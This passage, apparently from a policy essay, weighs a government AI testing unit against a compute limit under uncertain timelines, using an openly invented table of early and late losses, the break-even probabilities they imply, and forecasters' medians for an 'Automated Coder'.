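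A premature compute limit does more damage. It delays useful products and medical research, may favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and may push development to other countries. Sarma and colleagues warn that such harms are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. But a late limit may be useless, since the dangerous system would already exist and others might have copied it.

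The figures below are invented to show how the two decisions differ. The last row gives the probability of the earlier date that would make the expected losses from acting too early and too late equal. This probability is the loss from acting too early divided by the sum of the two losses.

| | Testing unit | Compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from acting five years too early | $0.5 billion | $500 billion |
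| Loss from acting five years too late | $10 billion | $500 billion |
| Probability of the earlier date that justifies acting now | About 5% | 50% |

A government should build the unit whether it puts the chance of the earlier date at 10% or 60%, but two governments with those estimates would disagree about the compute limit. If the danger were the Automated Coder, the two main forecasters at the AI Futures Project would also disagree about the limit. Kokotajlo's April median of mid-2028 implies a chance above 50% that the Automated Coder arrives by the end of 2029, while Lifland's median of mid-2030 implies a chance below 50%.

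The estimate of harm matters as much as the date. If acting too late would cost $2 trillion instead of $500 billion, a 20% chance of the earlier date would be enough to justify the limit. A timeline model cannot supply that estimate of harm. In the meantime, the government could draft the law and set up monitoring of large computing facilities. This would cost far less than the limit and would let officials impose one quickly if they decided it was needed after a trigger such as the automation of half of AI research.
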